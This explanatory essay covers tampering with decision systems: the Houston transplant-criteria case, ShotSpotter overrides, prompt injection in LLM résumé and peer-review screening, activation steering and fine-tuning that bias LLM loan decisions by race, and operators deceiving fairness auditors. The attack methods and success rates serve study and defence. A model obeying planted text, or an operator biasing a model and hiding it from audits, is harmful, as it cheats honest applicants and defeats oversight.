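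A patient's entry also describes the donors the patient could accept. The OPTN form includes fields for maximum donor age, minimum and maximum donor weight, and whether the patient could accept a liver from a donor exposed to hepatitis B. These limits have a medical purpose. For example, a large adult's liver will not fit inside a small child.

When a liver becomes available, a computer program produces a list of possible recipients, called a match run. It leaves out patients whose criteria the donor does not meet and ranks the rest, largely by how urgently they need a transplant. The filter uses hand-written rules, but the urgency score, known as MELD, is closer to a learned model because statisticians fitted its weights to the survival of past patients.

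Suppose the patient with the highest urgency score in a region accepts donors up to 70 years old who weigh between 45 and 120 kilograms. A liver from a 48-year-old donor weighing 80 kilograms would be offered to this patient first. If someone changes the maximum donor age to 5 and the minimum weight to 120 kilograms, the program correctly applies the new limits and leaves the patient out of the match run, so the hospital with the next patient gets the offer. The first patient still has the highest score and is still listed as active on the waiting list.

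Federal prosecutors allege that John Stevenson Bynon Jr., who directed liver transplants at Memorial Hermann-Texas Medical Center in Houston, did something similar to five patients between March 2023 and March 2024. A grand jury indicted him on January 14, 2026 on five counts of making false statements in health care matters. The government has yet to prove these accusations. Becker's Hospital Review's *Memorial Hermann resumes liver transplant program* mentions a patient "listed as a 300-pound toddler". Because the criteria describe donors, this probably means the entry would have allowed only a liver from a 300-pound toddler.

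Newsday summarises what the indictment alleges about each patient:

- One could not receive an offer for about 149 days and died in February 2024.
- One could not receive an offer for about 69 days and died in December 2023, during surgery to receive a new liver.
- One needed an urgent transplant and died in December 2023, two days after Bynon allegedly entered the false criteria.
- Two went to other hospitals and received transplants there.

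The patients, their families and other members of their care teams did not know about the entries, according to *Houston transplant doctor indicted for making false statements in patients' medical records*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Texas. Medicare, the public insurer, kept paying for care as though the patients could receive organ offers. Prosecutors have not given a motive.

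The hospital stopped its liver programme in spring 2024 after finding what it called "a pattern of irregularities" in the donor criteria. It said one of its doctors had admitted changing records (Stengle and Johnson, 2024, *Houston hospital says doctor's changes to a database made patients ineligible*). Bynon's employer, the University of Texas Health Science Center at Houston, defended him as a caring surgeon whose survival rates were among the country's best. Survival rates after surgery provide little evidence about this allegation because they leave out patients who die before getting a transplant.

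The transplant network also blamed the hospital. In February 2025 it imposed its most severe sanction, declaring the hospital a member "not in good standing". Bay News 9 (2025) reports that the network found manipulated donor criteria, poor communication with patients and between teams, and a "retaliatory environment". If any colleagues noticed the odd criteria, fear of retaliation could help explain why they did not speak up, but the finding does not establish that anyone noticed.

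### The surgeon's defence

Bynon has pleaded not guilty. After his first court appearance, his lawyer, Samy Khalil, told reporters, "Everything that he did was lawful and in good faith." In a motion to dismiss the case, described in ABC13's *Former surgeon accused of altering patient records* (2026), the defense acknowledges that Bynon changed the criteria for the five patients. It argues that they were too ill to survive a transplant, and that he kept them on the active list until their health improved. It also says the changes were consistent with guidance that UNOS issued because of Covid-19.

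The dispute is now about whether the entries were false, rather than who changed them. A maximum donor age is partly a medical judgement, unlike a blood type, which a laboratory can check. A surgeon who believes that no liver would help a patient this month could see entering criteria that no donor can meet as a way of recording that belief.

The network's own definitions make this harder to accept. OPTN (2024) defines an active candidate as someone "currently suitable for transplantation and eligible to receive organ offers". By Bynon's account, the five patients were not yet suitable, and the waiting list has an inactive status for such patients. The Covid-19 guidance might have allowed an exception if it still applied, but the United States ended its public health emergency in May 2023, about two months into the period covered by the indictment.

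Even a good medical reason would not settle whether patients and their care teams should have been told. If prosecutors are right that patients and some of their care team did not know, a patient who believed an offer could come any day had no reason to seek a second opinion at another hospital. The two patients who went elsewhere after the hospital's discovery became known received transplants. Their recovery makes it worth asking medical experts whether they were fit for surgery months earlier, though it does not prove that they were.

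According to an unsigned PureSource News report, prosecutors replied at a hearing on the motion that a jury should consider the defence's arguments, and the judge did not rule immediately. The report gave June 22, 2026 as the trial date. The charges were still pending on August 18, when *Former Memorial Hermann transplant physician accused of falsifying patient records* (Parker, Saavedra and Martinez, 2026) reported that Bynon was due back in court two days later. Families of patients who died have also sued him.

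### Relabelled sounds in gunshot detection

More than 140 US cities were using ShotSpotter, a gunfire detection system, by early 2023. Microphones on utility poles and light posts pick up loud bangs, and a learned model classifies each one as gunfire or something else, such as fireworks or a helicopter. An employee then listens to the recording, looks at the sound wave and decides whether to alert the police. The company, now called SoundThinking, aims to do all this in less than a minute.

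In January 2023 the Associated Press reported on a confidential company document that gives these reviewers broad discretion to overrule the model. It tells them to consider whether the sound has the rhythm of gunfire and whether the pattern looks like "a sideways Christmas tree". Sufficiently compelling audio can outweigh everything else.

The company said in 2021 that reviewers disagreed with the model about 10% of the time. It sent 291,726 gunfire alerts that year. At that rate, reviewers would have overridden the model around 30,000 times, perhaps more, because they also listen to sounds that never become alerts.

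One of these overrides became an issue in a murder case. In May 2020 someone shot Safarian Herring in a car in Chicago, and about three months later police arrested Michael Williams, who had been driving. ShotSpotter's model had classified a noise from that night as a firecracker with 98% confidence, and a reviewer had quickly relabelled it as a gunshot. Williams spent nearly a year in jail before a judge dismissed the case for insufficient evidence.

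The override may still have been correct. If the model's confidence is accurate, about 2 in every 100 sounds that it labels firecrackers with 98% confidence are something else, and reviewers are there to catch those. The reviewer can't have been trying to incriminate Williams, who was not arrested until months later. Robert Maher, an expert on gunshot detection at Montana State University, told the Associated Press that some recordings are ambiguous enough that "you can convince yourself it is a gunshot".

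A second change in the same case caused more argument. The company's first alert gave one street address for the sound, and its later report for the court gave another, on the street where Williams had been driving. The company says an engineer corrected the address to match the location its sensors had identified. The Associated Press clarified its original story after the company supplied the full alert, which also contained maps and coordinates. The company denies moving the location at the request of police, and several other outlets corrected or withdrew reports that it had.

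In its reply to the original story, SoundThinking argues that it did not put Williams in jail. It says the alert did not lead police to arrest anyone at the scene, and that prosecutors asked for a detailed report only in February 2021, about six months after the arrest. It also says its reports cover outdoor gunfire, not shots inside a car, and that this limitation probably helped Williams get out of jail. Even if all of that is true, it does not settle how much the alert influenced the decision to charge him. The Associated Press says police and prosecutors used ShotSpotter data as evidence when they charged him.

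The company also says it protects its recordings with hashing, which produces a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Hashing helps ensure that a defence expert hears the same sound the reviewer heard, but it cannot show whether "gunshot" was the right label.

It is unclear whether reviewers improve on the model. The company says they do and cites an accuracy of 97%, which an analytics firm it hired has verified. Geoffrey Morrison, a forensic voice scientist, worked on a study in which people were worse than software at recognising voices. He told the Associated Press that he didn't know whether the same was true of gunshots, and that the company should test it. Max (2023), in *SoundThinking's Black-Box Gunshot Detection Method*, calls the technology untested and unvetted. SoundThinking replies to such criticism that courts have admitted its evidence in more than 200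 cases, but a court can admit evidence without anyone having measured how often the reviewers are wrong.

There is no evidence of manipulation in the Williams case. Reviewers were allowed to overrule the model. The company says publicly that a person checks every alert, but it argued in court for more than a year that the document on how reviewers decide was a trade secret. The case matters here mainly because a dishonest override would look the same as an honest one.

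### Would an audit have noticed?

Each change came to light in a different way, and none of them through an audit of how the model treated people on average.

| | Zhengzhou | Houston | ShotSpotter |
|---|---|---|---|
| What someone changed | The code's colour, or the information behind it | The donor criteria, which the defence says was lawful | The model's label for a sound |
| What the person affected could see | A red code on their phone | Nothing, because no offer came | Nothing until the court case |
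| What exposed it | Depositors and the press | The hospital's own investigation | Evidence in pretrial hearings |

Zhengzhou has more than 12 million residents, so the 446 depositors in the city made up fewer than 4 in every 100,000. An auditor who measured how often the app gave people the right colour would have seen no change, even when comparing men with women or young people with old. Comparing customers of the four banks with everyone else would have revealed the pattern, but nobody would have thought to do that before the depositors complained.

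The Houston programme was far smaller, with about 40 people waiting for a liver, so five patients could affect its averages. The public data contained a warning. Stengle and Johnson report that 4 patients died or became too ill for a transplant in 2021, 11 in 2022 and 14 in 2023, and that the death rate on the waiting list was higher than expected. Bynon's employer said that he treated unusually sick patients, which would also raise the death rate.

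The alleged changes don't explain most of that increase. The indictment covers nothing before March 2023, and the numbers had already risen by then. Only two of the three deaths it describes happened in 2023, and without those two the total for that year would still have been at least 12. The indictment may not include every change, but on the known facts, an auditor who investigated the death rate might have found the altered criteria while looking for something else.

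An auditor of ShotSpotter would see that reviewers overrule the model about 10% of the time, but that figure could be the same whether the reviewers were correcting mistakes or favouring the police. To check accuracy, the auditor would need to know what made each noise, which is often unknown.

A better method is to rerun the unchanged model on the stored information and compare its answers with the recorded results. This would flag the red codes if officials had simply overwritten the colours. It would also flag the sound in the Williams case and tens of thousands of other overrides, so someone would still have to decide which ones to investigate. Like any check on past decisions, it works only if the operator kept the original information.

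Rerunning the matching program would not reveal the problem in Houston, because the same criteria would exclude the same patients. Similarly, recalculating Colombia's poverty scores from false answers mostly reproduced the scores on file. The auditor has to check the inputs. For liver patients, the auditor could count how many of the previous year's donors met each patient's criteria. For most patients, the count should be in the hundreds or thousands. If it is zero for someone on the active list, a second doctor should ask why. The hospital has since introduced routine audits and now requires two people to validate any change to the criteria, according to ABC13's *Memorial Hermann reactivates abdominal transplant program 1 year after scandal, hospital says* (2025).

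## Language models that screen people, 2023 to 2026

The transplant database in Houston stored patients' details separately from the matching rules. A language model, the kind of learned model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, takes in rules and personal details as a single piece of text. An employer screening applicants might write in ordinary English that the job needs five years' experience with databases and that the model should rate each candidate as a strong, possible or poor match. Software pastes the applicant's résumé underneath and sends everything to the model, which writes a recommendation. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) lists LinkedIn and Indeed among the platforms that use language models in hiring.

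Anyone with access to the instructions can change the criteria in seconds. Applicants also gain some influence because, as *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) explains, they supply part of the text that the model works from. If a résumé contains a sentence addressed to the model, the model may follow it as if the employer had written it. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

### Text addressed to the model

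Some job applicants already hide text in their résumés to manipulate screening models. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 résumés held by hireEZ, a recruitment software company, for text that a machine can extract but a person cannot see, such as white letters on a white page. Their detector flagged 2,030 résumés, about 1%. Manual checks suggested that about 86% of the flags were correct and that most of the rest were accidents, such as fragments of a watermark. The researchers call 1% a lower bound because the detector may also miss cases. They found none in a sample of 100 unflagged résumés, but that sample is too small to rule out a rate of 2% or 3% among unflagged résumés.

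More than 90% of the flagged résumés contained hidden keywords or work experience but no command to the model. That leaves about 140 with commands, or 1 résumé in 1,400. Applicants were already hiding keywords in 2019 to sway software simpler than language models. In the dataset that goes back to 2019, the share of résumés with hidden text rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in late 2025. Zhang and colleagues had no data on who got interviews, so their study cannot show that hidden text kept any honest applicant from getting a job.

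Experiments give a better idea of whether planted text works. Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, paired LinkedIn profiles with job advertisements and had models rate 150 pairs as no match, a potential match or a strong match. They then added text to the profiles and counted how often the rating rose.

| Model | Command to the model | Hidden keywords | Invented experience | False notice that the job's requirements had changed |
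|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% | 8% | 19% | 51% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 39% | 14% | 29% | 33% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 13% | 7% | 40% | 98% |
| GPT-5 Mini, high reasoning | 21% | 9% | 17% | 38% |
| GPT-5 Mini, minimal reasoning | 92% | 94% | 97% | 96% |

Adding keywords, the method real applicants favour, was among the least effective methods on most models, though it may work better on the keyword-matching software that often filters résumés first. Letting GPT-5 Mini reason at length before answering cut the success rate from about 95% to about 20%. With minimal reasoning, the rates were so similar across four very different kinds of added text that the model may have been reacting to almost any addition, which would be a different weakness from following planted commands.

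When a model ranks candidates instead of rating each one separately, moving one up moves others down. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) had two models rank ten invented candidates for an IT support job. When all ten were equally experienced and one résumé contained a planted sentence, DeepSeek-V3.2 moved that candidate up about four places on average. GPT-4o-mini moved the candidate up 2.4 places when the sentence was a command but only 0.6 when it was praise. When half the pool had ten years' experience and half had five, DeepSeek moved a less experienced candidate up 6.5 places in response to a command.

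The advantage from planted text shrank as more candidates used it, and had nearly vanished on DeepSeek once about 80% of them did. Planted text is easy to add, like the easily faked features in strategic classification. An honest applicant competing with nine who cheat would presumably come last.

Newer models have been tested in academic peer review. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had 12 models review 898 conference papers with and without a hidden instruction. The instruction raised the scores of 76% of the papers that Gemini-3-Flash had first scored below 8 out of 10. For GPT-5.4, the figure was only 9.5%.

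Some authors have also hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their manuscripts. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) lists 18 such manuscripts, but finding an instruction does not show that it worked. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested one of these instructions on GPT-4o, which gave very favourable reviews even without it. In *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, Keuper (2025) got acceptance rates of up to 100% with simple hidden text, but many of the models accepted more than 95% of papers without it.

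Both hiring experiments used models from 2025 or earlier. Some later models resist planted instructions much better, at least in general tests of AI agents. *GPT-Red* (2026), a paper from OpenAI, reports that under 4% of attacks succeed on GPT-5.6. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models, with success rates ranging from 0.5% to 8.5%. But progress is uneven. *INFUSE* (2026) found an average attack success rate of 19.6% across the models it tested, and GPT-5 did worse than the smaller GPT-5-Nano.

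If 1 applicant in 1,400 plants a command, an employer with 10,000 applicants will receive about seven of them. Probably none will work at a success rate of 4%, but six or seven will at 92%.

### Defences and their cost to honest applicants

An employer can instruct the model to reject anyone who tries to cheat, or train it to recognise commands that do not belong in a résumé. When Mu and colleagues compared these defences, planted text succeeded about 42% of the time with neither, 32% with the instruction, 27% with the training and 16% with both. But the instruction also raised false rejections by 12.5% and the training by 10.4%, so some applicants who had planted nothing would be rejected because of the defences.

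Barach recommends marking where the résumé begins and ends, and telling the model to treat everything between the markers as information to assess. The software must first delete any copies of the markers from the résumé. Otherwise, an applicant could insert an end marker early, and the text after it would appear to come from the employer. Barach tested this on a simulated screener, which cannot show how often a real language model would treat the marked text only as information.

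Software can also look for hidden text before the model receives it. Two general-purpose detectors that Zhang and colleagues tried caught at most 7% of the résumés with hidden text, largely because they look for commands and most applicants hide keywords. A third flagged nearly every applicant. The researchers' own detector checks whether a person could see each piece of text on the page, regardless of its content, and costs about a hundredth of a cent per résumé. About one in seven of its flags was wrong, so an employer should have someone look at the page before rejecting anybody. The detector would also miss a planted sentence in ordinary black type, which a human reader could catch.

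### Edits to the operator's instructions

An insider who can edit the operator's instructions can affect every later applicant without knowing how to program. A well-documented case involves a public chatbot, so it shows how such an edit can happen but not how it would affect people being screened.

In the early hours of May 14, 2025, someone at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, changed the instructions for its chatbot, Grok. Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that the company said the change was unauthorised and had bypassed its review process. xAI did not say what happened to those responsible. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI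 had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February. These explanations come from xAI, which had an interest in blaming a rogue employee.

xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions, change its review process and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team, according to SpaceDaily. In July it had to remove another directive after Grok started calling itself "MechaHitler", as Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports. Whatever xAI had put in place by then, it had not kept harmful instructions out.

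Grok's users noticed the May change quickly because the answers were public and unrelated to their questions. A screening model with altered instructions could keep producing rejections that look ordinary, and each applicant would see only their own.

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) tested how much such an edit could change loan approvals. The two Bank of England researchers, writing in a personal capacity, created pairs of mortgage applications with identical finances and different names, one typical of White Americans and one of Black Americans. With ordinary instructions, Google's Gemma-3 approved 27.3% of the applications with White-associated names and 27.1% of those with Black-associated names. The researchers then had a second language model rewrite the instructions repeatedly, keeping versions that lowered approvals for Black-associated names and left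 those for White-associated names roughly unchanged.

The researchers ran this search four times. On new applications, the most effective instructions led Gemma-3 to approve 37.6% of applicants with White-associated names and 10.0% of those with Black-associated names, a gap of 27.6 points. The best instructions from the other three searches produced gaps of 21.6, 7.8 and 1.8 points. None of these instructions openly told Gemma-3 to discriminate, which it refused to do when asked directly.

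A reviewer who read the instructions would still have a fair chance of catching the worst ones, because the two most effective versions told the model to consider the applicant's name, which a mortgage policy should never do. The versions that did not mention names had much less effect, though a gap of 7.8 points would still matter to the people refused.

### Adjusting features inside the model

Someone who controls the computer running a language model can alter its decisions without changing the application or the instructions. As the model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Some concepts correspond roughly to a direction in those numbers. To find the direction for sex, researchers run applications with male and female names through the model and subtract one group's average activations from the other's. This direction is an internal feature that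 the model computes, unlike the features in a scorecard, which are facts that someone enters.

Karvonen and Marks used language models' internal features to make simulated hiring fairer. They took about 110 real résumés from IT workers, changed the names and pronouns to suggest a Black or White man or woman, and asked models whether to interview each candidate. The instructions always included one of four warnings against bias. When the models had little information about the job, the warnings kept the gaps in interview rates between groups close to zero.

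The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as a company's name, the job's location and text about its culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always favouring Black candidates over White ones and women over men. With Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model, the racial gap rose from 2 points to 11. The gaps favoured the same groups when the researchers removed the passages about diversity from Meta's description of its culture.

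The models' explanations did not reveal the problem. Claude 4 Sonnet's decisions on 63 résumés changed with the name and pronouns, but its written reasoning never mentioned race or sex. A rejected candidate who asked for reasons would have received a plausible account of weaknesses that the model had overlooked in an otherwise identical résumé.

To remove the gaps, Karvonen and Marks moved every application to the midpoint between the groups. Suppose applications with women's names average 6 along the direction for sex and those with men's names average 2. The software moves an application at 5.5 to 4, and does the same to one at 2.5. In symbols, the new activations are

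v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is the original list of activations, u is the direction scaled to length 1, v·u is the application's position along it, and b is the midpoint. Anything in the activations unrelated to that direction stays the same.

The adjustment cut the gaps to under 2.5 points in every test, and usually to under 1. It also worked on résumés that had no names but mentioned a historically Black college, which had been enough to sway the models. Karvonen and Marks could try it only on models whose weights are public, because it requires access to the activations. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

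The adjustment also led the smaller of two Gemma-3 models to recommend more candidates for interviews in the realistic setting, 67.0% compared with 53.5% before. Closing the gaps alone probably wouldn't explain the whole increase. An employer with a fixed number of interview slots would have to raise its standard, and some candidates would miss out on an interview as a result.

The previous experiment covered only two racial groups, two sexes and one occupation. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) tested 29 models on simulated candidates for 177 occupations. Models trained to follow instructions chose women 13% more often than equally qualified men and Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, but disabled candidates 6% less often than others. An employer who corrected only for race and sex would still disadvantage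 disabled candidates.

### Turning the adjustment the other way

The same technique can push applications away from the midpoint. In simulated mortgage decisions, Tripathy and Buckmann took 32 applications with White-associated names that Gemma-3 had approved, and added the direction that separates Black-associated names from White-associated ones. Adding it strongly enough in the middle layers turned almost all the approvals into refusals.

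Two further tests make it less likely that a large disturbance of any kind would make the model refuse. Pushing approved applications with Black-associated names in the opposite direction produced few refusals, and directions computed from two sets of names of the same race had much less effect. The result does not hold for all models, since the asymmetry was reversed in Qwen2.5, a Chinese model.

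This comes close to a working attack on one group, but someone would still have to choose which applications to push, because pushing them all would probably lead the model to refuse nearly everyone. Retraining can build the targeting into the model instead. Tripathy and Buckmann made a 12-billion-parameter model consistently biased against applicants with Black-associated names by training 5,888 added parameters on 500 pairs of applications, using less than a dollar's worth of computing.

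All these applicants were invented, and neither Karvonen and Marks nor Tripathy and Buckmann report anyone adjusting internal features to harm real people. An employer who rents a model over the internet usually cannot access its activations, but the company running it can. Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues warn in *Noise Out, Bias In* (2026) that checking a model's weights and instructions would not reveal bias that someone adds while the model is running. Running a clean copy on the stored applications might reveal it, although language models can give different answers to the same text even without tampering.

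## Testing a model whose owner may cheat, 2017 to 2026

Outside auditors often have neither a clean copy of the model nor the stored applications to run it on, so they have to use a black-box audit. They send the operator real or invented cases and see only the answers. The method works on both rule-based scores and learned models because it doesn't require looking inside them.

Suppose an auditor sends a lender 200 applications from men and 200 from women. The lender approves 110 of the men and 90 of the women, so the demographic parity gap is 10 percentage points. With a sample this small, chance alone can move the estimate by 10 points either way, and halving that error takes four times as many applications.

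The result also depends on the tested model being the one that decides about real applicants, which the auditor cannot check from the model's answers. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, point out that regulators usually have to announce an audit in advance, which gives the operator time to prepare. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, cite a Reuters report that Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names Japanese regulators were using to look for scam ads in its public ad library, repeatedly ran the same searches, and deleted what it found. The library is an archive, not a decision model, but an operator that recognises an auditor's test cases could treat them specially in the same way.

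The assumption can also fail without any cheating. An employer that rents a language model does not control when the supplier changes or retires it. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) therefore treats an audit result as a description of what one model name returned on one date, and that description may stop being true. *CertClaim* (2026) found that existing methods for checking whether a service still runs the model it claims to run either wrongly flag honest suppliers or miss modified versions of that model.

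Asking the operator to explain its answers does not solve the problem, because an operator can also supply misleading explanations.

### Changing the model after the audit

Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, studied an operator that answers the auditor honestly and then switches to another model. They assume the new model must give the same answers on the cases the auditor tested, because the auditor could send those cases again. They call an audit manipulation-proof if every model the operator could switch to under this rule has a gap within a chosen margin of the auditor's estimate.

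An accurate audit can fail this test badly. Suppose a lender approves 100 of the 200 applicants in one group and refuses everyone in another. The auditor tests a random 100 of the 200, finds that the lender approves 50 of them, and correctly estimates a gap of 50 percentage points. The lender can then change its decisions on the 100 untested applicants without contradicting anything it told the auditor. Refusing them all cuts the gap to 25 points, and approving them all raises it to 75.

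The auditor can do better if they know what kind of model the lender uses. If the lender approves everyone above a threshold on a scale from 1 to 1,000, the auditor can ask about an applicant at 500, then at 250 or 750 depending on the answer, and keep halving the remaining range. Ten questions are enough to find the threshold, and the lender cannot then move it without contradicting an earlier answer. A hundred random questions would probably still leave several possible thresholds.

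Yan and Zhang extend this idea to other types of model. The auditor keeps track of every model that fits the answers so far, and picks the next question to minimise the number of further questions needed in the worst case. When all the remaining models have nearly the same gap, the auditor stops and reports the midpoint of the range. Finding the best question takes far too much computing, so they also design a faster method that needs only somewhat more questions. The faster method still requires fitting many trial models, which is impractical if the operator's model is large.

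### When clever questions stop helping

The threshold example works because each answer rules out many possible models. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, considered a model so flexible that it can give any combination of answers. Learning how such a model treats one person reveals nothing about how it treats anyone else. They prove that no method of choosing questions then beats random sampling, because the range of gaps the operator could switch to depends only on how much of each group the auditor tests:

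range = 2 − (share of group A tested + share of group B tested)

Suppose each group has 1,000 people, the operator approves half of each, and the auditor tests a random 200 from each. In each group, about 100 of the tested people were approved and about 100 were refused, and the operator cannot change those decisions later. The operator could still end up approving between about 100 and 900 people in either group. The gap in approval rates could therefore be anything from about 80 percentage points in favour of group A to 80 in favour of group B, a range of 160 points, or 1.6 as a proportion.

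Suppose the auditor somehow knows the decisions in advance and tests 200 people from group A whom the operator refuses and 200 from group B whom it approves. The operator can then favour group A by at most 60 points and group B by up to 100. This shifts the range but leaves its width at 1.6.

Most real models are less flexible than this. Godinot and colleagues tested four types of learned model on three datasets, using audits that covered 10% of each. On the two larger datasets, linear models, which add up weighted features, and simple neural networks left an operator little room to change the gap. The most accurate versions of the models also left little room on these datasets. But an operator could gain room by choosing a more flexible version of its model, and in most cases this lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Godinot and colleagues conclude that regulators need more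 than black-box access, and getting that further access usually takes legal powers.

### Knowledge that the auditor keeps private

An operator can also lie during the audit by sending the auditor fair-looking answers while continuing to use its real model on everyone else. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose catching this with cases whose true outcomes the auditor already knows.

Suppose an auditor has 500 old loan files and knows who repaid. The lender's model is wrong about 75 of them, which is normal for a good model on this task. To hide its gap, the lender changes 40 answers, 30 of which were right and 10 wrong. That leaves 95 wrong answers, and an auditor who knows that 75 is normal has reason to be suspicious.

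This method works only if the lender does not know what the auditor will accept. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that an operator with that knowledge can always pass, as long as some set of answers looks both fair and plausible. An auditor who uses a public dataset therefore gives the operator a way to cheat. The method also fails if the auditor's files show no gap between the groups, because answers altered to look fair then fit the files at least as well as honest answers.

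They tested the idea on machine-learning models that predicted employment from US census data or recognised features in photographs of celebrities. To simulate the dishonest operator, they applied standard methods for making a model fairer only to the answers the auditor would see. These methods could hide gaps of 10 to 20 points, often the model's entire gap, though hiding a larger gap usually made the answers disagree more with the auditor's labels.

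They then set a limit on errors, based on the most accurate model they could train, and increased the audit to as many as 5,000 cases. When the task was to tell whether a person was smiling, the gap that an operator could hide shrank towards zero. In the other three tests, an operator could still hide some of it. Smiles are easy to recognise, so honest models make similar numbers of mistakes and extra ones stand out. Fraud is much harder to predict, so a dishonest benefits office could probably hide its false answers among many ordinary errors.

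### A bound on the damage

How much worse could a model become after an honest audit? Verma, Padala and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated an amount by which a sufficiently flexible operator can always widen the gap, however well the auditor chooses the cases:

(N − B) / s_max

B is the number of cases the auditor can test, and s_max is the number of people in the larger group. N is the number of people whose decisions the operator would change to make the gap as wide as possible, by approving everyone it currently refuses in the group it favours and refusing everyone it currently approves in the other group. If B is larger than N, the bound is zero.

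If two groups have 1,000 people each and half of each group is approved, N is 500 + 500 = 1,000. If an auditor tests 400 cases, the bound is (1,000 − 400) / 1,000 = 0.6. The operator could pass the audit with no gap between the groups and then approve 800 people in one group and 200 in the other.

The auditor in this calculation uses all 400 tests on people whose decisions the operator would want to change, and must know which group the operator will favour. This sample gives a misleading estimate of the current gap. If the auditor instead tests 200 people from each group and needs an estimate within 5 points of the true gap, another formula from Verma and colleagues gives a bound of 0.79, or 79 points, almost the same as the 80 points available to the operator after a random audit.

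These figures describe a worst case. To reach a gap of 60 points, a lender would have to approve as many applicants as it could in one group and refuse as many as it could in the other, whether or not they could repay. It would lose money, and refused customers with good records would complain. It would also need a model that can fit any set of answers. When Verma and colleagues tried to make logistic regression models and neural networks as unfair as possible after an audit, the gaps stayed below the bounds. Larger audits reduced the gaps further, and testing borderline cases worked better than testing random ones, especially on the neural networks. This is consistent with the result about random sampling, which concerns models flexible enough to fit anything.

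### Hiding the audit in a larger set

An operator that lies during an audit may need to change very few answers. The minimum is the part of the gap between the two groups that it has to hide, multiplied by the size of the smaller group. Suppose an audit covers 400 people, 200 in each group. If the gap is 11 percentage points and the auditor tolerates 10, the operator has to hide 1 point, which requires changing 2 answers (0.01 × 200).

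The auditor can mix in check questions, which are cases for which the model's real answer is already known, perhaps because someone submitted them earlier as an ordinary customer. If the operator changes the answer to one of them, the auditor has caught it. The 2026 paper by Godinot and colleagues gives the chance of this as

1 − (1 − q × m/n)^k

where n is the number of cases in the audit, m is the number of altered answers, k is the number of check questions, and q is the chance that the operator fails to recognise a check question. With 20 check questions that the operator never recognises, the auditor has about a 10% chance of detecting 2 altered answers among 400, and an 88% chance of detecting 40.

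The paper's protocol, called an oblivious audit, tries to push the operator towards the higher number:

1. The operator and the auditor agree on a large set of cases, say 2,000.
2. The operator runs its model on all of them and stores the answers in a table. It sends the auditor a fingerprint of the table, so it cannot change the answers later.
3. The auditor secretly picks 400 of the cases at random, adds a few check questions from the same set, and retrieves only those answers.
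4. The auditor calculates the gap and compares the check questions with their known answers.

The third step uses private information retrieval. Suppose the table has four answers and the auditor wants the third. The auditor sends the numbers 0, 0, 1 and 0, each encrypted. The operator cannot read them, but this kind of encryption lets it do arithmetic on them. The operator multiplies each number by the answer in the same position and adds the results, which gives an encrypted copy of the third answer. Only the auditor can decrypt it, and the operator never learns which answer it sent.

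A larger set makes the audit harder to cheat only because the operator does not know which 400 of the 2,000 cases the auditor will draw. If the operator lowers the gap across all 2,000 cases to exactly 10 points, about half of all possible samples will still show a larger gap, and the operator will fail the audit if one of those is drawn. A check question is no more likely to hit a changed answer in the larger set, because hiding one percentage point of the gap takes 10 changes in 2,000 balanced cases and 2 in 400, which is the same share.

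A standard sampling calculation suggests that, to pass 95% of the time, the operator would have to overcorrect, lowering the gap across the 2,000 cases to about 2.6 points by changing about 84 answers. With 20 check questions, changing that many answers would raise the chance of detection from about 10% to about 58%.

Godinot and colleagues calculated the effect for models trained on three datasets and an operator that wanted to hide half of its gap. The agreed set was always twice the size of the audit. The figures in the table are based on an assumed 20 check questions, each with an 80% chance of going unrecognised.

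| Prediction and groups | Answers altered, ordinary audit | Answers altered, oblivious audit | Chance of detection, ordinary | Chance of detection, oblivious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card default, by gender | 38 of 6,750 | 152 of 13,500 | 9% | 17% |
| Reoffending, by race | 39 of 1,389 | 156 of 2,778 | 37% | 60% |
| Hate speech, by language | 7 of 18,225 | 26 of 36,450 | 0.6% | 1.1% |

The operator changes about four times as many answers. Half of that increase comes from the larger set and does not affect detection. The rest comes from the operator removing its whole gap to be safe, when it needed to hide only half. An operator willing to accept some risk of failing could change fewer answers, so the detection rates for the oblivious audit may be too high.

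The last row shows how little protection a small group gets. The smaller language group made up only 8% of the posts, so altering a few answers was enough to change its rate. Even with 50 check questions, the chance of detecting this was under 3%. An auditor can raise that chance by choosing a set with more people from the smaller group.

At one bit per answer, a table of about a million yes-or-no decisions takes up 128 kibibytes. Fetching one answer from a table that size took about a thousandth of a second, after some preparation. The operator's largest computing task is running its model on every case in the larger set.

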